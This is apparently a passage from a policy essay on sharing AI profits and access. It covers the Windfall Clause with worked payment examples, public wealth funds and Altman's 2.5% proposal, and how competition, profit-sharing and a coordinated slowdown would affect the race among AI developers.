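People without access to the best AI could still receive some of the money it earns. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustrative version, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

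World output is about $120 trillion a year, so payments would begin at $120 billion of profit. A company that earned $200 billion would give away 1% of $80 billion, or $0.8 billion. One that earned $2 trillion would pay

1% × $1.08 trillion + 20% × $0.8 trillion ≈ $171 billion.

The proposal relies on companies signing while such profits seem unlikely, when a promise that would bind them later should seem cheap. That period may be ending, because Alphabet's profit in 2025 was already about $132 billion. A company could also avoid paying by moving its profits to another firm or spending them on more chips.

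OpenAI's history suggests that such promises are easy to abandon. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its charity, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A windfall clause would need an outside party with the right to enforce it.

Companies would find it harder to avoid contributing to a public wealth fund if the law required it. Alaska has invested some of its oil income since 1976 and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. In 2021 Sam Altman suggested that large American companies pay 2.5% of their market value into a national fund each year, in shares. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, its contribution would be $35 billion, or about $100 for each American. The fund would help people pay for AI, but a developer could still refuse to sell its strongest model. People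 in other countries would benefit only if Congress chose to include them.

### More competition and more haste

More competition could widen access but also make AI more dangerous. Vipra and Korinek accept that a dominant developer may take more account of accidents and misuse than competing developers, who push one another to release products quickly and spend less on safety. The race models described earlier mostly predict the same.

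Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. This is one competitor's own account, and such pressure works only on practices that recruits or customers can observe, so it does little about hidden shortcuts in a training run.

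A right to switch clouds, equal treatment for application companies and a few thousand public chips give more people the use of AI without adding a frontier developer to the race. Forcing Nvidia to divide its chips more evenly could add one, because a small developer might then catch up with the leaders. Sharing the profits might make the race safer, because in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams take more precautions when they lose less by coming second. A windfall clause would have this effect only if the losing developers or their owners received some of the money.

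A joint slowdown by the leading developers could widen access. If the leaders halved their speed while open-weight developers four months behind continued at the original speed, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and close after eight months. In practice it might take longer, because the followers learn partly from the leaders' models. Once the gap closed, anyone with enough chips could run the strongest models, and nobody could recall them. A slowdown meant to reduce the danger would therefore have to include the open-weight developers too.
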